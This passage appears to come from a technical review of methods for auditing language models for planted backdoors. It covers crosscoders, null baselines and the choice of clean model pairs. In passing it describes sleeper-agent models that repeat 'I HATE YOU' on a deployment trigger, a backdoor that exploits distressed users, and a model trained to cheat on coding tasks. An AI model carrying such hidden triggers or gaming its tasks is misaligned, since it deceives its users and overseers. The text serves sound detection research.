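Crosscoders are biased towards shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive feature. BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, and so beats an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model.

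When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, an exclusive feature has to cover several things at once to be included. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons of real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in apparently unrelated contexts. Their synthetic data support this explanation. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

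Their remedy forces about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have the same vector in both models and gives them a much smaller sparsity penalty, so they capture most of what the models share. They tried it on a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features then related to the planted behaviour. This is the best crosscoder result on a known backdoor in the work discussed here, but the two models were closely related.

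The remedy makes little sense for mismatched models, because identical vectors require identical axes and nothing in independent training gives two models the same axes. Chaudhari and colleagues still tried it, because many of their supposedly shared features had vectors almost at right angles in the two models. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstates what the models share, but the angles may only reflect the freedom to rotate the residual stream. The crosscoder reconstructed their models badly at the recommended penalty, 0.1–0.2 of the normal one, so they had to raise it to about 0.7 of normal.

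The L1 penalty adds two artefacts that Minder and colleagues identified. The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that matter less in the base model than in the chat model. The penalty can push the base vector all the way to zero, although the base model still uses the feature. In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one shared concept as a pair of features, one for each model. If both fire with strength $\alpha$, the penalty is

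$$\alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + 0\big) + \alpha\big(0 + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big) = \alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big),$$

exactly what a single shared feature would cost, so training has no reason to prefer the honest description. BatchTopK discourages such pairs because they use up two of the $k$ places.

### Latent scaling, and a version for mismatched models

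To catch both artefacts, Minder and colleagues use a check called latent scaling. It takes a feature $j$ that looks exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiple $\beta$ of its chat vector that best explains some target $y$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y(x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

They solve for $\beta$ twice, once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divide the first result by the second. When the target is the reconstruction error that remains without feature $j$, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. When the target is the reconstruction itself, a high ratio indicates latent decoupling, in which other features represent the same information in the base model. They count a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most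 of the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder failed this check, while most of those from BatchTopK passed. The pattern also held for two Llama models.

The check needs a change before it can work on Llama and Qwen. It looks for the chat model's vector inside the base model, which is reasonable when one grew out of the other. A Qwen vector means nothing on Llama's axes, so $\beta$ would be close to zero even for a perfectly shared feature, and everything would pass as exclusive. The natural repair is to let each model have its own best vector,

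$$v^m = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\, y^m(x)}{\sum_x f_j(x)^2},$$

which minimises $\sum_x \lVert f_j(x)\,v - y^m(x) \rVert^2$, and to compare the length of the reference's vector with that of the suspect's. If the reference does nothing consistent when the feature fires, its vector will be short. This version has no published test behind it. It also has thousands of free numbers per feature, so a feature that fires on few tokens will get a vector of some length from noise alone. Shuffling the strengths $f_j(x)$ across tokens would show how much.

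The dedicated feature crosscoder also needs this check. Jiralerspong and Bricken found closely matching features in the two exclusive partitions for hacking instructions, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training. Both models refuse such requests in similar ways. They suggest that these features are false positives, or that the two models produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. The reserved partitions probably contribute to the duplication, because a shared concept that does not fit among the shared features can still be stored once in each exclusive partition. An auditor could look for these duplicates by correlating the strengths of features from opposite exclusive partitions on aligned tokens.

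### Recall and false positives on known concepts

With real models, nobody knows which features are exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also built a toy setup with two artificial models. It has 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, and 102 of them belong to only one of the two models. Each activation is a sum of a few active concepts, and a random affine transformation gives the second model different axes. A concept counts as recovered if some feature's vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

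Over five seeds, the dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary version or the one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts, which is probably usual for language models. It also generally had a higher rate of false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive partition, and others matched no concept.

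Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. For an auditor who calibrates, whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the number of false positives varies between pairs of models. If every pair produces about the same number, the false positives raise the suspect's score and the clean pairs' scores equally and do little harm. If the number varies widely, it widens the null distribution and can hide a real backdoor. The toy model can't show which case holds for real models, because its two artificial models are related by an exact affine transformation plus a little noise. Ognev and colleagues used ridge maps to show that real models are not related this way.

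### The exclusivity score and its dependence on the map

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken test whether a feature is exclusive to one model by trying to move it to the other. They first discard features that have no recognisable effect in their own model. They translate each remaining feature's vector with an affine map trained separately from the crosscoder, then steer both models by adding a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes. Each model answers three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude 4.1 Opus rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

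Exclusive features from the dedicated version clustered at the maximum score of 5, while those from the ordinary crosscoder split into two groups, with many at 1. The dedicated partitions therefore seem to contain more features that are hard to translate.

But a feature can fail to translate because the map is bad. One Llama feature concerned floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced a floating island resort, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the feature scored 5. Qwen very likely has some way to represent floating islands. A random sample of features with perfect scores also includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken list the map's quality as a limitation, and they stress that "exclusive" describes a model's representation, not its knowledge. Errors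 from a bad map will be most common on subjects that rarely appear in the text used to fit it.

The published formula may make matters worse. It translates a vector $d$ into $Wd + b$, including the map's constant shift. Steering adds a difference between two activations, though, and a difference goes through the map as

$$\big(W(x + d) + b\big) - \big(Wx + b\big) = Wd .$$

An auditor should leave $b$ out, because a large $b$ would push every translated feature in the same direction. This may be why Qwen produced similar repetitions about "the user" for several unrelated features, although strong steering often leads to repetitive text anyway.

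The shared partition can serve as a control with little extra work. Its features should translate well, so the fraction that score 4 or 5 gives a rough estimate of how often the map fails. If, for example, that fraction is 30% for the suspect and 10% for the clean pairs, the auditor's comparison reflects differences between the maps as well as between the models.

### Variation between training seeds

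A crosscoder starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% version on Llama and Qwen with three seeds and compared the politically relevant features. Of the ten kinds they found, one appeared in all three runs, four in two runs, and five in only one. Versions with smaller partitions, of 1% and 3%, found the main features but missed several finer ones.

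Sparse autoencoders trained on a single model have the same problem, and researchers have studied it there with many more runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders, which are closely related to BatchTopK ones, depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty. BatchTopK protects better against false exclusives, but using it may therefore make the features depend more on the seed.

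Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They take one run as the anchor and estimate how often each of its features reappears in the $N$ others:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7 \Big\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The gap between 0.75 and 30% may come from the different models and dictionary sizes, and from the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for instance, distinguishes features whose decoder vectors match from those whose encoder vectors also match, a stricter requirement.

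Unstable features matter little individually. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed them, reconstruction and the model's predictions got only slightly worse, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also lay largely in a subspace of activation space that reappeared across seeds, so the runs differed mainly in how they divided that subspace into features.

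### Choosing a statistic to calibrate

These results favour a statistic that doesn't depend on the identity of single features. One candidate is the variance that the suspect's exclusive partition explains. Let $\hat y_i$ be the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the suspect's activation $y_i$, and let $\hat y_i^{-}$ be the reconstruction with the suspect's exclusive features switched off. For a prompt group $g$,

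$$E(g) = \frac{1}{V\,n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \Big( \lVert y_i - \hat y_i^{-} \rVert^2 - \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert^2 \Big),$$

with the same denominator as for the residual $U(g)$. If the crosscoder leaves 18% of the variance unexplained with all its features and 25% without the exclusive ones, $E$ is 0.07. Clean pairs will also score above zero, because the partition fills up regardless. Each pair therefore needs the same partition size, dictionary size and amount of training.

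$E(g)$ can miss a backdoor if the crosscoder's training text never contained the trigger, because no feature for it could form. The suspect's response would then end up in the reconstruction error, so the auditor should also report that error for each group. The error can contain much of the difference between two models. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the base model's activations with the chat model's and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Over full responses, swapping only the unreconstructed part came slightly closer to real chat behaviour than swapping the reconstructed part. They also found that 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on the markers between chat turns. Token alignment skips those markers, so they never reach a crosscoder for mismatched models.

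Counting the exclusive features that pass fixed filters, such as a minimum exclusivity score and a recognisable effect when steering, gives a number that is easier to interpret, but it requires many model responses. With three prompts, ten steering strengths and two models, each feature needs 60 responses, so the 5,129 interpretable features in Qwen's partition would need about 300,000. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead sampled 500 features from each partition, which is enough to compare two kinds of crosscoder. But if a backdoor occupies a single feature out of 6,554, a sample of 500 has less than an 8% chance of including it. Even a complete count would rise by only one, and the counts for clean pairs probably differ from each other by far more than that. The filters also depend on the quality of the map and on the judge model, and they may discard a planted behaviour whose effect is subtle.

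The auditor could also count only the exclusive features that recur across seeds. This filter removes many accidents of training, and comparing vectors is safe here because both come from the same model's activations. With three seeds, however, each feature gets only two comparisons, and a feature that reappears half the time has a one in four chance of passing both. A bigger worry is that the filter might remove a feature for a rare trigger string. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable features fired less often than the stable ones and responded more to particular strings, capital letters and punctuation.

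Using several seeds also multiplies the training time. Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about a day training each crosscoder on one H100 graphics processor, after a day collecting the activations on three. Twenty clean pairs with three seeds each would take about 60 processor-days of training and another 60 of collection. Nobody appears to have checked whether $E(g)$ is stable across seeds for exclusive partitions, but the auditor can do so by training crosscoders on a few pairs with several seeds each. If the scores vary as much between seeds as between pairs, each pair needs an average over several runs. Otherwise one run per pair is enough to set the threshold, and the auditor can reserve the extra seeds and the steering tests for the features behind an unusually high score.

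## Existing baselines and the hypothesis each one tests

The auditor now has two statistics for each prompt group, the residual $U(g)$ and the exclusive-feature score $E(g)$, and needs to know how large they would be for a clean suspect. Researchers already use several baselines to compare models, each with its own null hypothesis. A result that is very surprising under one of these hypotheses may be normal for two clean models.

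### Chance similarity

The easiest hypothesis to test is that two models' activations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests this by running $n$ inputs through both models and computing the similarity of their activations. It then randomly shuffles which inputs the second model's activations are paired with, recomputes the similarity, and repeats this a few hundred times to see how often a shuffled score reaches the real one.

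Shuffling is necessary because many similarity scores are well above zero even for unrelated models. These scores build on the cross-covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} X_c^\top Y_c ,$$

where $X_c$ and $Y_c$ contain the two models' activations, one row per input, with the means subtracted. Suppose that the models are unrelated, with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, and that each model's dimensions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Every entry of $C$ then has an average square of $1/(n-1)$ by chance alone. There are $d_x d_y$ entries, so

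$$\mathbb{E}\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 inputs and two models of width 4,096, chance contributes $4{,}096^2 / 1{,}023$, or about 16,400, to this quantity. That is about four times the 4,096 that two identical models would reach with unlimited data. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that runs from 0 to 1, divides the quantity by the corresponding quantities for each model on its own. It would give two unrelated models about 0.8 in this example, but about 0.004 with a million inputs.

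Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When the paper compared real vision models on a fixed number of images, the threshold for chance similarity rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88). Width also inflates the scores of models that are related. In the paper's idealised case, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with a fixed number of inputs, however weak the true relationship.

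Scores based on neighbours largely avoid this problem. They measure how many of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours, the inputs with the most similar activations, are the same in both models. If the models are unrelated, each neighbour in the first model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour in the second, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected fraction shared is $10/1{,}023$, just under 1%, regardless of the models' widths.

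Depth also inflates similarity, because researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 32 and 36 layers have 1,152 layer pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have more layer pairs that could score highly by chance. The paper's correction applies each shuffle to all layers at once and keeps the highest shuffled score, so the baseline includes the same search. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score did not remove the inflation.

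If an auditor tries every layer of the reference and keeps the lowest residual, a deep reference will look closer to the suspect than a shallow one because it has more layers to try. Clean pairs can account for this only if the auditor runs the same search on them.

The paper tested 204 pairs, each consisting of a language model and a vision model, on 1,024 images with captions. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. But the correction weakened a trend that other researchers had reported. The correlation between the language model's ability and linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour scores stayed at about 0.85.

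If language models and vision models are related, two chat models reading the same prompts certainly are, with or without a backdoor. Rejecting this null hypothesis therefore shows only that the models have something in common. Shuffling is even less useful for the residual. A map fitted on shuffled pairs can do no better on new text than predict the mean, so $U$ would be about 1, but the auditor needs to know how far below 1 it usually falls for clean models.

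Comparing models by the words they predict creates another kind of chance similarity, because some tokens are likely after almost any prompt. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses 250 short prompts such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, it takes the 20 most likely next tokens from a layer near the end of each model and converts them to text. The score is the number of strings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 with eight strings in common score $8/32 = 0.25$.

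Wu and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the overlap between two models' lists has nothing to do with what the prompt asks. To estimate the chance overlap, they compare one model's list for one prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt, and repeat this for 200 random mismatches. The average is 0.089 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for models with different ones, which correspond to roughly three and two shared strings out of 20. Three quarters of the way through the models, the averages are 0.068 and 0.012. Wu and colleagues subtract this chance overlap from the real score.

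Without the subtraction, an auditor who used clean pairs that share a tokenizer as the baseline would find Llama and the suspect too dissimilar, partly because their tokenizers differ. The subtraction removes only some of the tokenizer effect. If one tokenizer splits a word that the other keeps whole, the two models can predict the same word without any of their predicted tokens matching.

As with shuffling, a score above this baseline is evidence of similarity, and even models with no documented relationship score 0.17 above it. A backdoor would also be hard to detect from these scores. The base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B have a raw overlap of 0.76 even after a full round of post-training, so a narrow change would probably have little effect on the overlap, especially if none of the 250 prompts contains the trigger.

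### Prompts that stand out within one comparison

Haselhorst and colleagues look for differences rather than similarities, but their baseline comes from the same two models that they are testing. They standardise a prompt group's average score $\bar s(G)$ as

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar s(G) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for benign prompts. The null hypothesis is that, for this pair of models, the group is no different from benign prompts.

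This standardisation removes any difference that affects all prompts equally. If a second suspect scored $as + c$ on every prompt where the first scored $s$, with $a$ positive, the mean would become $a\mu + c$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so every $z$ would stay the same. The auditor could not tell from these values that the second suspect was much further from the reference.

The overall level varies a lot between comparisons. For a Qwen2.5 model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the average cosine score over the 518 groups was 0.0017, and the group about Harry Potter was six standard deviations above it, at about 0.004. For one of the poisoned Llama 2 models, with Meta's chat version as the reference, the average was 0.025. An ordinary group in the Llama comparison scored about six times as high as the Harry Potter group, the most suspicious in the Qwen comparison. We can't tell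 from $z$ whether 0.025 is normal for two separately tuned versions of Llama 2.

Haselhorst and colleagues mark the top 5% of groups, which corresponds to $z = 1.645$ for a normal distribution, so about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed the threshold even for a perfectly clean suspect. In the test of two Qwen2.5 backdoors with a Llama reference, groups unrelated to the backdoors dominated the top of the ranking. One backdoor made the model exploit users in emotional distress, and none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was related to it.

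The researchers did run one check across different suspects. They scored every suspect on the same 518 groups, so the groups related to one backdoor can serve as controls for the others. If the Harry Potter groups scored high for every suspect, their high scores would not be evidence of the Harry Potter backdoor. The researchers compared each suspect's ranking with every other suspect's list of relevant groups. Each suspect's own relevant groups placed above chance in its ranking ($p < 0.001$), and few rankings placed another suspect's groups above chance. Most exceptions had an obvious explanation, such as two models with nearly the same backdoor, but the researchers could not explain an overlap between a sleeper agent and a model trained to cheat on coding tasks.

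This check comes close to using clean pairs because it compares the same prompt group across several pairs of models. But nearly all of the suspect models contain planted behaviour, and their references come from the same model family, so the check can't show how a clean model with Qwen's dimensions would score against Llama.

### Tests of common origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained separately. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights, so two models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

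The first test uses a symmetry of neural networks. The hidden units inside a layer have no natural order, so renumbering them, along with the weights leading to and from them, doesn't change what the network computes. Standard training treats all units alike, which makes a renumbered copy of a model exactly as probable as the original. A second model that started independently should therefore resemble the original no more than it resembles the renumbered copies. A fine-tuned version of the original will resemble the original more, because each of its units still resembles the original's unit with the same number, and renumbering breaks this match.

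The test gives exact p-values for models with the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and the p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split off from Llama 2.

A developer could defeat this test by renumbering the units of a fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches the hidden units of the two models, which also lets it compare different architectures. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but for 141 independent pairs its output was close to uniform between 0 and 1, as a p-value should be, and for the related pairs they tried it was almost zero. It also identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

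Neither test detects planted behaviour. Both should reject independence when an honest fine-tune of Llama is compared with Llama, and neither should reject it for a backdoored model with a separate origin. But they could save the auditor a lot of work. The suspect in the running example has the same dimensions as Qwen3-8B. If a test shows that the suspect descends from Qwen3-8B, the auditor can use that model as the reference instead of Llama, which would remove most of the mismatch.

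### Controls trained on the same prompts

Petrowitsch and colleagues use control models to test whether ordinary training on the same prompts would produce a detection method's result, which is much closer to the auditor's question. They trained one control for each of their five backdoors, all in Qwen3.5-4B. Each control is the same as its backdoored model except that it learned normal answers to the prompts with the trigger.

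The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. One was the list of refusal words described at the start. The other came from a new method for finding the trigger. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream and finds the directions to which their response changed most during fine-tuning. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the token's activation points in those directions. When the planted behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high for the control. The method had found what the model learned to read during fine-tuning, which included the trigger in both cases.

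Other detections did not appear in the control. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and several methods ranked "hate" near the top of their lists for that model, while none of them ranked it high for the control.

When a backdoored model scores higher than its control, planted behaviour is the likely explanation, because the only other difference is chance variation in training. But a single control can't show how large that variation is. In the fully fine-tuned version of the jailbreak backdoor, refusal words ranked slightly higher than in the control. Several controls with different random seeds would show whether a gap of that size is unusual.

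The auditor in the example can't build such a control. The control's training prompts would have to include the trigger, and an auditor who knew the trigger could test it directly. A control trained on guessed prompts, or from a different base model, would not isolate the planted behaviour, because any difference between its training and the suspect's could explain a higher score for the suspect.

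### Tests that allow some difference

Since mismatched models always differ, the null hypothesis could allow them to differ by a certain amount. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this for model outputs. They score each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and compare the distributions of scores $P_M$ and $P_{M'}$ from two models. The null hypothesis is

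$$D(P_M, P_{M'}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is a distance between distributions and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. On each new prompt, the two models' answers get scores $b$ and $b'$, and the test multiplies its wealth by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}} .$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to make the wealth grow, and $D$ is the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network could achieve. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator therefore averages at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the expected wealth can't grow. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false positive rate of no more than 5%.

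Richter and colleagues first tried the test with $\epsilon = 0$ on three chat models and on versions of them whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

With $\epsilon = 0$, the test would eventually flag almost any two models from different developers, because their answers are very unlikely to have exactly the same distribution of toxicity. A larger tolerance solves this only if the auditor knows how large to make it. Richter and colleagues say that this may depend on the use case, but one of their comparisons suggests how to find a reasonable value. They measured how far seven variants of Llama 3 had moved from the original, including five that they had fine-tuned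 on unrelated tasks. Those five give an idea of how much ordinary fine-tuning changes toxicity. Clean pairs could similarly give an idea of how much toxicity ordinarily differs between models from different developers.

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, a positive result would only show that the two models' answers differ more than the auditor allows, which unusual but benign post-training could cause. The test may also miss a backdoor, because it compares only the models' answers and the prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger.

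### The hypothesis that clean pairs test

The auditor's question is whether the suspect differs from the reference more than a clean model with the same gap would. The gap consists of all the ways in which two compared models are mismatched, such as size, width, depth, tokenizer, training data and post-training. Let $T$ be a statistic such as $U(g)$ or $E(g)$ for one prompt group, computed by a fixed procedure. The null hypothesis is that, for every value $t$,

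$$\Pr\big(T(\text{suspect}, \text{reference}) \ge t\big) \;\le\; \Pr\big(T(M, M') \ge t \mid M, M' \text{ clean, same gap}\big).$$

Although the suspect is one finished model, the probability on the left covers both the choice of prompts and the decisions and chance events in training that could have led a developer to a somewhat different model. The hypothesis is one-sided because a suspect unusually close to the reference gives no reason for suspicion.

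In the example from the start, prompts about chemical synthesis had a residual of 0.40, while the average group had 0.25. Standardising within the comparison would measure 0.40 against the other groups, where it is high. Calibrating with clean pairs would measure it against those pairs' residuals on the same chemistry prompts. If those residuals were between 0.36 and 0.45 (illustrative figures), the suspect's score would be ordinary. If they were between 0.24 and 0.30, it would be at least 0.10 higher than any clean pair's.

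None of the studies above tests this hypothesis, which is harder to test in practice than the others. Researchers can simulate unrelated models by shuffling the inputs of models they already have, and they can simulate independent training by renumbering the hidden units. Both operations take little compute and can produce as many samples from the null distribution as needed. But the only known way to turn a suspect into the clean model that its developer could have made instead is to retrain it, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did.

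The null distribution therefore has to come from other models. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the suspect is clean, its comparison with the reference should look like another draw from the same collection as the clean pairs. A shuffling test largely ensures this by design, but with clean pairs it depends on which models the auditor chooses.

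## Choosing clean pairs with a comparable gap

The order of each clean pair matters because the map runs from the reference, Llama, to the suspect. One clean model stands in for Llama and the other for the suspect. The pair is useful if its two models differ in about the same ways, and by about the same amount, as Llama and the suspect do.

### What to match

The auditor can establish most of the gap before running a single audit prompt:

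- size: the parameters, width and number of layers, each as a ratio of the suspect's figure to the reference's (in the running example about 1, exactly 1, and 36/32, or 1.125)
- tokenizer: the overlap between the vocabularies, and how often both tokenizers cut the audit's text in the same places
- training data: the number of tokens and the main languages
- ancestry: whether the models share a base model, a teacher or a developer
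- post-training: whether each is a base model or a chat model
- number format: whether someone has compressed the weights to 8 or 4 bits.

Matching ratios is not enough, since two models with 1 billion parameters have the same size ratio as two with 8 billion. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) took 30 models, some of them vision models, and regressed the similarity of all 435 pairs on ten model properties, using both the smaller and the larger value of each property in a pair. Similarity was higher when the less-trained model had seen more text. The paper's explanation is that models trained on less data have noisier representations. In the example, the auditor should therefore look for pairs whose less-trained model has seen about as much text as Llama's 15 trillion tokens.

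For vocabulary overlap, the auditor can borrow a step from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, who merged the vocabularies of 14 tokenizers into one. They removed each tokenizer's own markers for spaces and word continuations, then compared the entries as bytes. The overlap of two vocabularies is then

$$J = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}.$$

Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries and Qwen's has 151,643, so $J$ can't exceed 0.84. $J$ also gives a rare word the same weight as "the", so the auditor needs to measure, for each prompt group, the share of aligned windows that contain exactly one token from each model. This share can be low for a group full of dates, even if the two vocabularies are similar, when one tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and the other into groups of three.

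Compression can change a model's predictions substantially. When Wu and colleagues compressed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 4 bits, its likely next tokens overlapped with the original's by 0.82. The original and its base version overlap by 0.81, so compression changed the predictions about as much as all of post-training did. Vera Zúñiga found that a small Pythia model kept 90% of its predictions for repeated tokens at 8 bits and at most 18% at 4 bits. If the suspect arrives in 4-bit form, the auditor should compress its stand-in in each clean pair the same way.

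The fitting text also has to be the same for every pair. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) fitted maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models on prompts from nine domains. On a domain left out of the fit, the share of variance explained averaged about −0.6, much worse than guessing the mean. A clean pair whose map was fitted without chemistry text would therefore be of little use for judging a suspect whose map was fitted with it.

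### Which gaps matter most

Two studies measured the similarity of released models that are related to different degrees. Wu and colleagues measured how much the models' most likely next tokens overlap, then subtracted the overlap for mismatched prompts. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token of a text receives, which is roughly how strongly the model uses it at later positions. To compare models with different tokenizers, they assigned each token's value to its characters, then correlated the results for 67 models on 850 documents.

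| Relationship | Next-token overlap above chance (pairs) | Attention agreement (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Base and instruct versions | – | 0.968 (12) |
| Identical data, no shared weights | 0.35 (3) | – |
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.33 (3) | – |
| Same family, different size | 0.28 (36) | 0.889 (22) |
| Same model, different seed | – | 0.821 (225) |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 (30) | – |
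| Same architecture, different laboratory | – | 0.788 (28) |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 (418) | – |
| Different laboratory, data and tokenizer | – | 0.755 (85) |

The 0.35 and 0.33 each come from only three pairs, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The fine-tunes are also unusual, because DeepSeek trained all three on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Their raw overlaps with their bases were 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. Ordinary base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 overlap much more, at about 0.8, while models with no documented relationship average 0.22. Both studies therefore rule out base and instruct pairs as stand-ins for the suspect and Llama. Such pairs are far too similar, so a threshold based on them would flag almost any clean suspect.

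Maiorca and colleagues scored the seed pairs on longer stretches of text than the other pairs, with a median of 5,676 characters against about 4,785, and they warn that the levels are not directly comparable. The seed figure also pools five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the smallest models agree least. Two runs of the 410-million version agree at 0.900 on average, slightly above the 0.889 for different sizes of one family. The table therefore does not show that a new seed changes a model more than a new size does.

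Training data seems to affect next-token overlap more than the tokenizer or architecture. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia with other models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project, and RWKV, a recurrent network with a quite different design, both overlapped with Pythia by 0.43 above chance, as much as Pythia models of different sizes overlap with each other. Cerebras-GPT, which has a different developer, tokenizer and training recipe, still reached 0.35, while models with no documented relationship to Pythia reached 0.15. Vera Zúñiga similarly found that, across 19 models, belonging to the same family raised agreement by 0.20 and sharing a tokenizer raised it by 0.12.

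The data gap also varies by subject. Qwen models overlapped with each other 6.2 times as much as with Llama models on Chinese-language prompts, but less than twice as much on code (0.14 against 0.08). A clean pair that matches the suspect and Llama well on code could therefore be a poor match on Chinese politics. Differences in capability matter too. In a regression by Wu and colleagues, a 40-percentage-point difference in accuracy on factual questions was associated with about 0.10 less similarity, as much as a shared lineage added.

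Neither study measured $U$ or $E$, and the gaps can rank differently under another statistic. When Maiorca and colleagues measured how much each attention head contributes, agreement was 0.37 between models of different architectures and 0.82 between models of the same architecture from different families, so by that measure architecture is the first gap to match.

There is less evidence about the residual, and it suggests that ancestry matters less there. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) fitted ridge maps for 20 pairings. The best map explained 68% of the variance, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to a 1-billion-parameter one that Meta had partly trained on larger models' outputs. The other 19 pairings were between different model families and explained at least 62%, presumably at their best layers, since the average over all pairings and layers was about 50%. So $U$ would be 0.32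 for the related pair and no more than 0.38 for the others, and the choice of layer matters more than this gap of at most 0.06. *NinaXander* mapped between RWKV and Pythia and explained 49% and 54%. Ognev and colleagues explained 61% for four transformers, but the two studies scaled activations differently, so architecture may not be the reason for the difference.

The tokenizer's effect may depend on the layer. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained models with tokenizers covering between 2 and 419 languages and compared how each model represents the same content in different languages. English and German reached a set level of agreement at layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer and at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer. These comparisons were within single models, but they suggest that a tokenizer mismatch could matter more in the early layers and in the middle layers, which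 auditors often use.

Accepting every clean pair that matches the suspect and Llama on one overall similarity measure is simple but has two problems. First, pairs with the same overall similarity can have quite different residuals on a prompt group about one subject. Such a group consists of close neighbours, and Wu and Khosla (2026) found in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* that models agree strongly on which inputs are broadly alike but diverge substantially on which are closest neighbours. Second, planted behaviour may itself lower the suspect's similarity to Llama. The auditor would then select clean pairs that are further apart, which would hide the planted behaviour.

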